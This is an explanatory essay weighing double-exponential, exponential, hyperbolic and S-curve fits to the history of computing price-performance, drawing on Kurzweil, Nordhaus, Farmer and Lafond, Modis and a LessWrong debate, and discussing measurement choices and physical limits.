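# Is a double-exponential fit to computing price-performance justified, given physical limits?

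## What price-performance is and which curves are fitted to it

The price-performance of computing is the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Analysts usually state it as floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per $1,000 of hardware, where a floating-point operation is an arithmetic step on numbers that may have a fractional part. Price-performance has risen by many factors of ten since the mechanical calculators of 1900, and forecasters fit curves to that history to extend it. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil chose a double exponential, which he defined as exponential growth whose rate "is itself growing exponentially". The definition appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Many other forecasters use a plain exponential. Critics object that physics limits how small and energy-efficient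 a computing device can become.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post by moridinamael on the discussion forum LessWrong, added one point to Kurzweil's chart, AMD's $269.99 RX 7600 graphics card. Moridinamael's fitted curve had a doubling time of about 0.93 years in 2023, while recent studies had found two to three years. Moridinamael argued that the studies found slower growth because they covered only a few recent years, and so captured a single technology, the graphics processor, as its growth was levelling off. According to the post, computation would be about 10 times cheaper by 2030 under an exponential and closer to 1,000 times cheaper under the double exponential.

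The factor of 1,000 is a rough estimate. If the doubling time stayed at 0.93 years, price-performance would grow by a factor of about 185 over seven years. Kurzweil's published equation, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, gives about 260. When a reader asked how the curve could yield 1,000, moridinamael answered that the fit was "eyeballed", that the chart seemed to show growth of about three orders of magnitude, and that the true number was probably at least two orders. With a factor of 260, the double-exponential forecast is still 26 times the exponential one.

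A commenter called the double exponential "very questionable" and asked whether any theory supported it and whether the fit allowed for the fundamental limits of computation. A transistor can't be smaller than an atom. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Moridinamael replied that the chart has price in its denominator. Chips can become cheaper without becoming faster, which makes the case mainly an economic one. The objection was about performance and the reply was about price, both of which are hard to pin down.

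### What goes into the number

Older datasets measure computing speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second of any kind, and newer ones use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. The choice of unit changes the measured trend. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey of four long data series by the research group AI Impacts, reports estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008 from one database of processors. MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, while FLOP/s per dollar, on a benchmark called LINPACK, grew tenfold every 7.7 years. Over fifty years that difference compounds to a factor of about 270.

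LINPACK gives a measured speed, but many modern charts use peak speed, the rate a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. Real programs spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or from other chips. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced an index of AI hardware that includes memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures are totals for all the chips in use and don't account for price, but they suggest how much growth in peak speed can differ from growth in useful speed, which was faster in this case.

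Measured performance also depends on the number format. A processor can work on 32-bit numbers, or on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and need less circuitry. A chip designer who moves from 32 bits to 8 can therefore report a large increase in FLOP/s without better transistors. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray corrected for this by defining performance as operations per second times bits per operation, so that an 8-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 32-bit one. Most later charts don't make that correction. *Trends in GPU price performance* (2022), a study of graphics processors, tracked 32-bit speed instead, and a note added later says that in a general sense this "might have been slightly wrong / misleading".

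In the LessWrong thread, Moridinamael's table of recent hardware listed Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card, at 82.58 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Another commenter pointed out that this was the card's general-purpose speed on 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. Its tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices, reach 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1,321 trillion if one also counts operations that the chip skips because half the numbers in a block are zero. The same card at the same price therefore delivers 5.2 × 10^13, 4.1 × 10^14 or 8.3 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000, depending on which speed one uses. The highest figure is sixteen times the lowest, a bigger difference than the whole improvement that the exponential forecast expected by 2030. The table also listed the RX 7600 as an 8-bit device, though the post itself gave almost the same speed as 32-bit.

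Price can mean what a buyer pays for the chip or the cost of using it, which adds electricity, cooling, networking and the building. Google mostly rents out its TPUs, which are chips designed for AI, and does not sell them at retail, so moridinamael estimated a purchase price of $4,730 for one model, partly from hourly rental rates. A purchase price also includes the seller's profit margin, which rises when chips are scarce. Inflation matters too. Because $1,000 bought far more in 1900 than it does now, a chart that ignores inflation understates the long-run gain. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) avoided this in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* by converting all prices to 2004 dollars.

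The choice of machines also affects the curve. Nagy and colleagues kept only record-holders, meaning machines that beat every earlier one in the data. An average over all machines on sale would be lower and could have a different slope.

### Five curves

Here y(t) is price-performance in year t. On a logarithmic chart, each step up the vertical axis multiplies y by the same factor, so the slope of the line is the growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by that slope. The formulas below for the first four curves follow Nagy and colleagues but omit their term for random error.

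An **exponential** curve follows ln y = α + βt. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and its doubling time is constant at ln 2/β. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, has this form.

A **piecewise exponential** follows ln y = α + βt up to a break in year τ, and ln y = α + βt + γ(t − τ) after it. On a log scale, it is a straight line whose slope changes from β to β + γ at τ, where the doubling time changes to a new constant. The curve can have more than one break. Gray saw three growth periods in his data, with price-performance doubling every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with discrete electronics, and every year from 1985 with large integrated circuits. The formula does not predict when the next break will occur.

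A **double exponential** has the form ln y = ζ + exp(η + θt), with θ > 0. On a log scale, the curve steepens over time. Its growth rate, θ exp(η + θt), doubles every (ln 2)/θ years (about 57 years in Kurzweil's version). The doubling time of y shrinks by a constant percentage each year but never reaches zero, and y is finite at every date.

The **hyperbolic** curve is ln y = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt)), with λ below zero. This means that y grows in proportion to 1/(T − t)^c, where c = −1/λ and T is a fixed future year. The curve bends upward and becomes vertical at T, because the doubling time shrinks by the same number of days each year until it reaches zero. Since infinite performance is physically impossible, a hyperbola must stop fitting before T, even if it fits the past perfectly. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the plain exponential.

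The logistic form of the **S-curve** is y = K/(1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))), where K is a ceiling. Far below K, the curve is nearly a straight line on a log scale, with a doubling time of ln 2/r. The growth rate is r(1 − y/K), so as y approaches K the line flattens and the doubling time lengthens without limit. Once y passes half of K, it cannot double again. The Gompertz curve, a related S-curve, is ln y = ln K − exp(η − θt). This is the double exponential with two signs reversed, which makes it level off at K instead of accelerating.

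Technology forecasters mostly use exponentials and S-curves. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that tested a forecasting method on data held back from the fit. The methods they list include Moore's law, logistic curves, Gompertz curves and several kinds of machine learning, but not the accelerating double exponential or the hyperbola. Their absence doesn't count against either curve, but it does mean that Kurzweil chose the double exponential without the usual record of tests on other technologies.

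### Why a good fit settles little

In a hypothetical series that illustrates the difficulty, $1,000 buys 1 unit of computation in year 0, 100 units in year 20 and 100,000 units in year 40. Growth speeds up, from a hundredfold increase in the first twenty years to a thousandfold increase in the next twenty. The table gives the values of five curves fitted to these three observations.

| Curve | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 | Year 80 |
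|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (best straight line) | 0.68 | 215 | 68,000 | 22 million | 6.8 billion |
| Piecewise exponential, break in year 20 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Double exponential | 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 3.2 billion | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 150 billion | none: infinite in year 71 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 1 million | 0.09 | 100 | 100,000 | 992,000 | 1 million |

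The piecewise exponential, double exponential and hyperbola all pass exactly through every observation. Twenty years later, the hyperbola is 1,500 times as high as the piecewise exponential, and after forty years the double exponential is 180,000 times as high as the piecewise exponential. The plain exponential misses the middle observation by a factor of about two, which is easy to overlook on a chart spanning five orders of magnitude.

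A single logistic curve, or S-curve, can only bend downward on a logarithmic chart, so it cannot follow a rising growth rate. In the table, it passes through the last two observations but misses year 0 by a factor of eleven. That miss would not matter to someone who believes that a new technology took over around year 20. The ceiling of one million is arbitrary, since a logistic curve with a ceiling of a billion would pass through the same two observations.

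Three invented points are an extreme case, since a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three points that bend the right way. Real series are longer but noisier. Nagy and colleagues found the same problem in series that mostly reach back to the nineteenth century. Their fitted curves lay close together over the years with data, but "the extrapolations diverge wildly".

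### The price of hardware and the price of AI performance

People in this debate often also cite the falling price of getting an AI system to reach a given score on a benchmark, or standard test. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this price was falling 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. OpenAI's o3, from January 2025, could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

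A 13-fold annual fall means halving about every three months, far faster than the double exponential implied for the 2020s. But hardware accounts for only part of the fall. The cost of an answer is the number of operations it takes times the price of an operation, plus the seller's margin. Better algorithms and smaller models reduce the number of operations, and competition reduces the margin. Kurzweil's chart shows only the price of an operation. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the Epoch AI study, gives the study's comparison figure for computing, a 1.51-fold annual fall in price between 1940 and 2001. If hardware still improved at that pace, everything else would account for the remaining factor of about 8.6 a year.

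Landauer's limit and the size of atoms constrain what a machine can do with each joule and each square millimetre of silicon, but they do not determine how many operations are needed to answer a question in chemistry. AI could therefore keep getting cheaper for some time after hardware stalls, so a fast fall in the price of AI is weak evidence that hardware is still on Kurzweil's curve.

The 13-fold figure is approximate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold to 24.5-fold a year for individual mathematics tests. Developers may also train models for the tests, and a customer who stays with one model misses much of the saving. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter at first but by 32% a quarter two years later, so the halving time for a fixed level of performance lengthens over time.

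## The case for a double exponential

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, the points curved upward instead of forming a straight line. By his reading, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

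The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described a similar pattern in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), with a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980. Those gains correspond to doubling times of four and two years.

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson keeps the chart up to date. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), he calls the trend a double exponential and gives a doubling time of one year for the most recent 35 years. The next edition, *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), shows a 10^21-fold gain, which implies an average doubling time of about 1.8 years. Its top right point is a forecast for 2026, for an analogue chip from Mythic, whose technology Jurvetson has invested in.

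### Kurzweil's equation

Kurzweil summarised the curve in an equation, which appears in the 2001 essay and again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*:

S = 10^[6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00]

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The curve approaches a floor of 10^−11 in the distant past. It is 6 orders of magnitude above that floor in 1900 and 20.4 orders above it in 2000, so its height above the floor, in orders of magnitude, grows by a factor of 3.4 per century.

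For 2023, the exponent on 3.4 is 1.23, and 3.4^1.23 is about 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so S is 10^16.03, or about 1.1 × 10^16. The doubling time in any year is 4.1 years divided by that year's power of 3.4, which gives 0.91 years for 2023.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
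| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 0.7 years |

The equation agrees well with Kurzweil's verbal account. It gives an average doubling time of 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966.

Kurzweil used the curve to date several milestones. In the 2005 appendix, he estimated that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, and projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023 and one cent would buy it around 2037. Around 2049, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as ten billion brains. These dates depend little on the estimate for the brain. The 2001 essay used 2 × 10^16 and reached the same years, because doubling takes only about eleven months at the curve's pace. The appendix also gives 10^19 calculations per second for simulating every neuron in detail, which would delay the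 first milestone only to 2031.

Kurzweil notes in the essay that the data from 2000 onward are based on the simple calculations that neural networks use, which cost at most a hundredth as much as a conventional processor's calculations. He estimated that a factor of 100 was equivalent to about six years of progress at the time. The equation has no jump in 2000 to account for such a factor, and Kurzweil presents it as a match for the twentieth-century machines. It is therefore unclear whether the projected and historical parts of the curve measure the same thing.

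Proponents of a double exponential sometimes describe the trend as an ordinary exponential. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* uses the term "double exponential" but also says that general capabilities such as computation tend to follow "a pure exponential". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes the growth from 1939 to 2023 as exponential, "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. The newer chart omits the earlier electromechanical machines to keep the comparison fair, but that alone would not make the line straight. Under the old equation, the doubling time should have fallen from 2.5 years to 0.9 over the same period, making the line almost three times as steep at the end as at the start. The book also reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, a smaller gain than the equation implies.

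### One technology after another

Technologies mature, which is an obvious objection to any long extrapolation. Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm, his word for a generation of computing technology, follows an S-curve, and he counts Moore's law as one of these curves. In his account, the long trend continues because engineers move to a new paradigm when the old one runs out.

The chart covers five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In an essay reprinted in the anniversary collection *celebrating* (2020), Kurzweil uses vacuum tubes as an example of one paradigm replacing another. Manufacturers shrank the tubes until they could make them no smaller and still keep the vacuum. The transistor, which worked differently, then replaced the tube. The same essay explains the one-year doubling time of the integrated-circuit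 era. Every two years, chipmakers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip and the transistors ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled.

Moridinamael used this argument in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* to explain why recent studies found doubling times of two to three years. But a short study period cannot explain the discrepancy by itself. If Kurzweil's equation held exactly, a study of the years 2006 to 2021 would find a doubling time of about one year. The longer doubling times mean that growth in the studied period was slower than the equation predicts. For price-performance to return to the curve, a new technology would have to grow faster than the curve until it caught up. Moridinamael allows that no such technology may arrive and that 2023 may mark the end of the trend.

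A chain of S-curves traces a plain exponential if each technology improves at the same rate as its predecessor and takes over on time. A double exponential requires each technology to improve faster than the last. Kurzweil expects this because better computers help engineers design the next ones and because success attracts more investment. Jurvetson adds that new technologies combine existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows very rapidly as inventions accumulate.

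The successor also has to arrive on time, or the curve will plateau. Kurzweil predicted that when Moore's law ended, another technology would take over "without missing a beat", as quoted in a review in The New York Review of Books. His evidence is that new paradigms have replaced earlier ones at least four times. Those transitions make another more plausible, but they are a small sample for predicting when it will happen.

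In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years*, Jurvetson sees the lead pass again, from Intel's general-purpose processors to Nvidia's graphics processors, and then to chips designed specifically for neural networks. According to Jurvetson, graphics processors won because they do many small calculations in parallel, which suits deep learning. Their success shows that a better chip design can keep price-performance rising after an older design stalls. But the move from relays to vacuum tubes replaced the switch itself, whereas Nvidia's processors use the same kind of transistor as Intel's and so face the same limit on how small a transistor can be.

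### The answer to physical limits

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicts that Moore's law will end by 2019, when transistor features will be only a few atoms wide. He proposes three-dimensional computing as the sixth paradigm. Chips are flat, and stacking circuits would add computing power without smaller components. Kurzweil cites the brain as a precedent. Each connection between neurons performs only about 200 calculations per second, ten million times slower than the electronic circuits of 2001, but about a hundred trillion connections work at once in a three-dimensional structure.

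One candidate technology was the carbon nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms that can serve as a circuit component. Kurzweil estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as a human brain. His essay also lists three-dimensional silicon chips and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing. Jurvetson prefers analogue computing inside memory, which represents numbers by continuous physical quantities and calculates where the data are stored. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years*, Jurvetson says it performs 6 to 10 times as many operations per joule as digital chips, even on an old manufacturing process, and thinks a modern process could raise the advantage to 100 times or more.

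These gains are large by ordinary standards but would sustain a double exponential only briefly. The essay estimates that a million brains perform 2 × 10^22 calculations per second. Even if a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry with that capacity cost only $1,000, Kurzweil's curve would pass that level around 2040. A hundredfold gain from analogue chips would sustain about six years of growth at the rate for 2023.

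Kurzweil expected the ultimate limits of matter and energy to become an issue only "within a couple of centuries". That may hold for a slower trend, but it does not hold for his own equation through 2100. The equation gives about 2 × 10^58 calculations per second per $1,000 for that year. If each calculation erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit would require the hardware to release more heat than 100 billion Suns. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could escape that limit, but the essay's model includes neither such a change nor a ceiling.

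### Reasons to trust the long trend

In the 2023 post, Moridinamael admitted to not knowing what technology could deliver the forecast thousandfold gain in seven years. Moridinamael argued that people in earlier decades could not have named the next paradigm either, and that a responsible forecaster should not bet against a curve that had held for 123 years. A commenter on the post added that people who declared further improvement impossible had so far always been wrong.

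Another reason for confidence is that the trend appears not to depend on economic events. According to Jurvetson, the Great Depression, the world wars and later recessions made no meaningful difference to its long-term course. If so, the trend depends on something more durable than the fortunes of particular companies.

The curve's fit after 1995 is less certain. Moridinamael asked readers to take his word that the machines between 1995 and 2023 remained "essentially on-trend", but the one card his post added delivers less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil's equation gives for 2023.

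Moridinamael also argued that anyone who made ten-year forecasts with a plain exponential during the past century would have been wrong every time, by a growing margin. If Kurzweil's equation is exactly right, a forecaster in 1920 who extended the average growth rate of the previous twenty years would have underestimated price-performance in 1930 by a factor of 1.5, and one who did the same in 2000 would have underestimated it in 2010 by a factor of 2.8. The errors do grow, but they are small compared with the 450-fold rise that the equation gives for 2000 to 2010. A forecaster who used the growth rate of the year 2000 itself would have been off by a factor of only 1.4.

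Most of the gap between the tenfold and 260-fold gains forecast for 2030 also comes from disagreement about how fast price-performance is growing now, because a plain exponential that starts at moridinamael's growth rate already gives a 185-fold gain. The shape of the curve matters much more over several decades.

### Tuomi's objections to the data

The innovation researcher Ilkka Tuomi challenged both the popular versions of Moore's law and the data behind Kurzweil's chart. His paper *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* argues that people had stretched Moore's observation about chip manufacturing far beyond its original assumptions. As the economist Arnold Kling summarised the argument in *The Pessimist*, the data tended to show a doubling time longer than the usual eighteen months, perhaps closer to three years, whichever version of Moore's law one chose. Over twenty years, doubling every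 three years gives a hundredfold gain, compared with a millionfold gain from doubling every year. Tuomi also saw progress in computing as a response to demand, which conflicts with Jurvetson's view that the trend runs independently of the economy.

Tuomi and Kurzweil were due to debate the law of accelerating returns at a Stanford conference in 2003, according to Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration* (2003). In *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003), Tuomi disputed the chart's price for the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe from 1959, and its date for Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Tuomi also objected that machines often ran below their rated speed.

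The date of Babbage's engine affects the start of the curve. A reader of *Moore's Law over 125 Years* noticed that the chart places an "analytical engine" at about 1898, although Babbage's design dates from 1837. The reader suggested that the point might represent a machine Percy Ludgate designed in 1909. A machine that lay on Kurzweil's curve in 1898 would lie about 1,200 times above it in 1837. Babbage never completed the engine, so its speed and price are estimates.

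Rated speeds are a problem only if the gap between rated and actual speed changes over time. If every machine ran at half its rated speed, the whole curve would move down by a factor of two and keep its shape. If modern machines fall further short of their rated speeds than early ones did, the chart overstates the acceleration.

Kurzweil generally argues that uncertain inputs barely affect the forecast. In his 2001 essay, he says that an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain's capacity would shift the predicted dates by only a few years. The milestone dates show that this is correct for an error in the target, such as the brain's capacity. An error in the historical data can matter more, because it changes the shape of the curve.

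The forecast is especially sensitive to the values for mid-century machines such as the IBM 7090. If the correct value for 1950 were ten times higher, and those for 1900 and 2000 were unchanged, a double exponential through the three points would bend less, and its 2023 value would fall from 1.1 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^14, a factor of 64. If the 1950 value were ten times lower, the curve would bend more, and its 2023 value would rise by a factor of about 320. One wrong price among 49 machines would have a much smaller effect, but a consistent tenfold error across the machines of the 1940s and 1950s could change the forecast by about two orders of magnitude. An error of that size is hard to see on a chart that spans more than fourteen orders of magnitude.

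## The case for constant growth rates and the case for levelling off

A smooth curve can describe the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart, but growth could also have been constant for decades at a time and jumped whenever the underlying technology changed. Forecasters who take this view extend the current period's growth rate, because they cannot predict the next jump from the historical record. Other critics expect the next change to be a slowdown, because exponential growth cannot continue forever.

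### Periods of constant growth

In *What Next?*, for example, Jim Gray described three growth periods, with doubling times of seven years, 2.3 years and one year. He remarked that progress seemed to be accelerating, which is much the same pattern Kurzweil saw. But Gray also warned that exponential growth "cannot go on forever", and he expected only several more years of yearly doubling.

The last of these rates may be partly due to software. For large servers, Gray attributes the yearly doubling to hardware that improved by 60% a year and software that improved by 40%. The hardware improvement alone would give a doubling about every 18 months.

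The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer and more careful record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). It covers 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus measured how many times per second each device could perform a standard bundle of tasks. One unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. His cost figures include capital and estimated running costs, adjusted for inflation.

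No single task suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several measures: addition speed for the early machines, formulas that combine speed and memory for the mid-century ones, and benchmark programs for the recent ones. Errors can accumulate across these links, so a colleague checked the result by running 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a personal computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this test, and 410 billion times as fast by the linked index.

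The table shows how fast the cost of a computation fell in each period and the halving time each rate implies. The rates are logarithmic, so a cost that halves every year has a decline rate of 69% a year.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
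| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

A statistical test put the main break in 1944, although the data could not distinguish that year from nearby ones. The transistor dates from 1947, so the break fits better with the arrival of relay and vacuum-tube computers. If the postwar data are split into just two periods, the cost of computing fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year after 1980, which gives halving times of 1.9 and 1.1 years.

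Nordhaus and Kurzweil disagree most about the years before the Second World War. Kurzweil's equation gives a 6,000-fold gain in price-performance between 1900 and 1940, while at Nordhaus's estimated rate the cost of computing fell by only about a fifth. This disagreement matters because early machines help determine how sharply a fitted double exponential bends. In Nordhaus's record, most of the acceleration happened in one jump. Nordhaus warns of large errors in the prewar data. He found 32 devices from before 1940 but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12.

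After that jump, the growth rate fell in each of the next three decades, more than tripled around 1985 and then fell again. Nordhaus could not explain the mid-century slowdown. In a double exponential the growth rate always rises, though noisy data could make it appear to fall.

The same figures also show that extending the current rate is unreliable. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the rate of the previous ten years would have expected computing to become about 9 times cheaper by 1995, but it became about 1,700 times cheaper. Kurzweil's equation gives a 160-fold gain for that decade, still too low by a factor of ten. In 1975, the same method would have overestimated the next decade's gain by a factor of about four.

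### How far to trust a constant rate

A constant-rate forecast therefore needs error bars. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived them from the price histories of 53 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, solar panels and many chemicals. Their model describes the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

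Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation s. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and adds it to the latest cost once for each year ahead.

A forecaster who fits a straight line through the whole history expects the price to return to that line after a bad year. In a random walk, a shock shifts the entire future path. Moridinamael hoped that a new technology might lift price-performance back to Kurzweil's curve, but if costs follow a random walk, a technology that has dropped below its old trend has no tendency to return to it.

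The variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is s²(τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from shocks that accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, whose effect increases with the forecast horizon. In the real data, each year's growth tended to resemble the previous year's, and allowing for this roughly doubles the variance.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting prices from past dates, using only the six years of data before each date. They made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted.

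Transistors show how large these errors can be. Over 38 years of data, the logarithm of a transistor's price fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with s equal to 0.24. The central forecast from the full history, allowing for correlated shocks, is a 150-fold fall in price over ten years, with a 95% range of about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. Over twenty years, it is a 22,000-fold fall, with a range of about 600-fold to 800,000-fold.

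For the first few decades, this uncertainty is larger than the difference between the two curves. Suppose Kurzweil's double exponential and a plain exponential start in 2000 at the same growth rate. They differ by a factor of 1.4 after ten years and 4.6 after twenty, while the error bars for transistors extend by factors of 10 and 37 in each direction. The gap between the curves takes nearly forty years to exceed the error bars. An accurate twenty-year forecast is therefore weak evidence for one curve over the other.

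Wright's law predicts costs from cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they lengthened the history from four yearly changes to sixteen, which is a reason not to estimate the current growth rate from just a few recent years. At horizons beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. If progress generally accelerated, it would have been faster than forecast, though few of the price histories are long enough to test this well.

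Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power. Their sample is thus biased towards continued progress, and their error bars may understate the chance that a trend stops. They also acknowledge the studies that found superexponential growth in computing, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less.

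### The argument that every trend is an S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. In his account, growth follows a logistic curve because it is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply quickly at first because each new rabbit can breed, then more slowly as the grass runs out.

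Kurzweil accepts that each computing paradigm follows an S-curve but expects new paradigms to keep replacing old ones. Modis answers that these successive S-curves are themselves part of a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves formed one large S-curve that ended when none were left to find.

Modis then estimates how much growth remains. When a logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, it differs from the matching exponential by 15%. He considers that difference too large to overlook, and uses it to put the ceiling at about seven times the present level. He adds that a process cannot seriously affect society before it has reached 10% of its potential. Since computing already does, its remaining growth should be roughly tenfold.

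Nordhaus's data contradict this last rule. A computation on the typical machine of 2000–2006 cost about 1/150 as much as on the typical machine of the 1990s, and about 1/350,000 as much as on that of the 1980s. Computers were already changing society in the 1980s and 1990s, yet their price-performance later improved far more than tenfold.

Modis's S-curve for Moore's law is weak evidence too, because he required it to reach a ceiling by the late 2020s. His estimate that transistor counts would grow less than eightfold came from Gordon Moore's expectation of three more chip generations. Modis also expects demand to run out before chips reach physical limits, as it did for ever-faster cars. That is possible, but cars have speed limits and human drivers, and it is less obvious why people would stop wanting cheaper computation.

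Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, is a better example for the levelling-off side. It stopped rising exponentially in 2004. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber write that Kurzweil's 2005 book nonetheless included a chart projecting exponential growth up to 2016. Semiconductor industry experts had made that projection in a 2002 roadmap without foreseeing the break two years later, and actual speeds fell well short of it.

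The break also undermined Kurzweil's explanation of the one-year doubling time, which relied on transistors becoming faster as well as more numerous. Without the gain in speed, the doubling time should have lengthened to two years.

Price-performance did not slow that much at first, even though one component of performance had reached its ceiling. Chipmakers began to put several processor cores on each chip, and computation per dollar, the quantity on Kurzweil's chart, kept growing. AI Impacts calculates from Muehlhauser and Rieber's data that it grew tenfold about every four years between 2000 and 2014, a doubling time of 1.2 years, which is slightly faster than the average since 1940.

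Progress in memory also slowed. For about twenty years, makers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years. From 1998 capacity doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. Prices can also stop falling because of an accident rather than a limit, as hard-disk prices did in 2011 when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories.

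Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) argue in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that S-curves describe single components, firms or product generations, while the best performance across a whole field improves exponentially, with random fluctuations. One of their examples is optical lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Its performance appeared to flatten, but only temporarily.

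This is good evidence against treating the first sign of a slowdown as the end of a trend. It is weaker evidence against a ceiling, because the growth of a technology far below its ceiling would also look exponential.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A little algebra shows why. The logistic formula given earlier can be rearranged as y = (K − y) exp(r(t − t₀)), where y is again price-performance, K the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the year in which y reaches half of K. Taking logarithms gives:

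ln y = (ln K − rt₀) + rt + ln(1 − y/K)

The first two terms form a straight line, as for an exponential. K appears in the first term only in combination with t₀. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint can therefore give the same line, so early data can determine ln K − rt₀ but not K itself.

Only the last term makes the line curve, and it is tiny when y is far below the ceiling K. The logistic curve lies 0.1% below the exponential when y is 0.1% of K, and 1% below when y is 1% of K.

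Real prices are much noisier than that. The typical yearly shock to transistor prices was about 24%, and the effect of a ceiling becomes that large only when y has passed a fifth of K, little more than two doublings from the ceiling. A long series helps to detect smaller effects, but only to a limited extent, because the shocks in a random walk accumulate and can bend the line even without a ceiling.

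Modis's own example of American oil shows the same thing. An exponential fitted cumulative production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve did. The curves separated only after 1951, when cumulative production had reached about 20% of the ceiling.

A trend that still looks exponential therefore sets a minimum for the ceiling but no maximum. If a 15% deviation would be visible and nobody sees one, the ceiling must be at least about seven times the present level, but it could also be a billion times higher. Modis uses his sevenfold figure as an estimate of the remaining growth, although it is only a lower bound.

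The ceiling of a fitted logistic curve can depend heavily on the choice of data. Modis fits one curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it flattens during this century at no more than about 10 billion people. He fits another to the past two thousand years of population data, in steps of fifty years, and its ceiling is 1.75 trillion.

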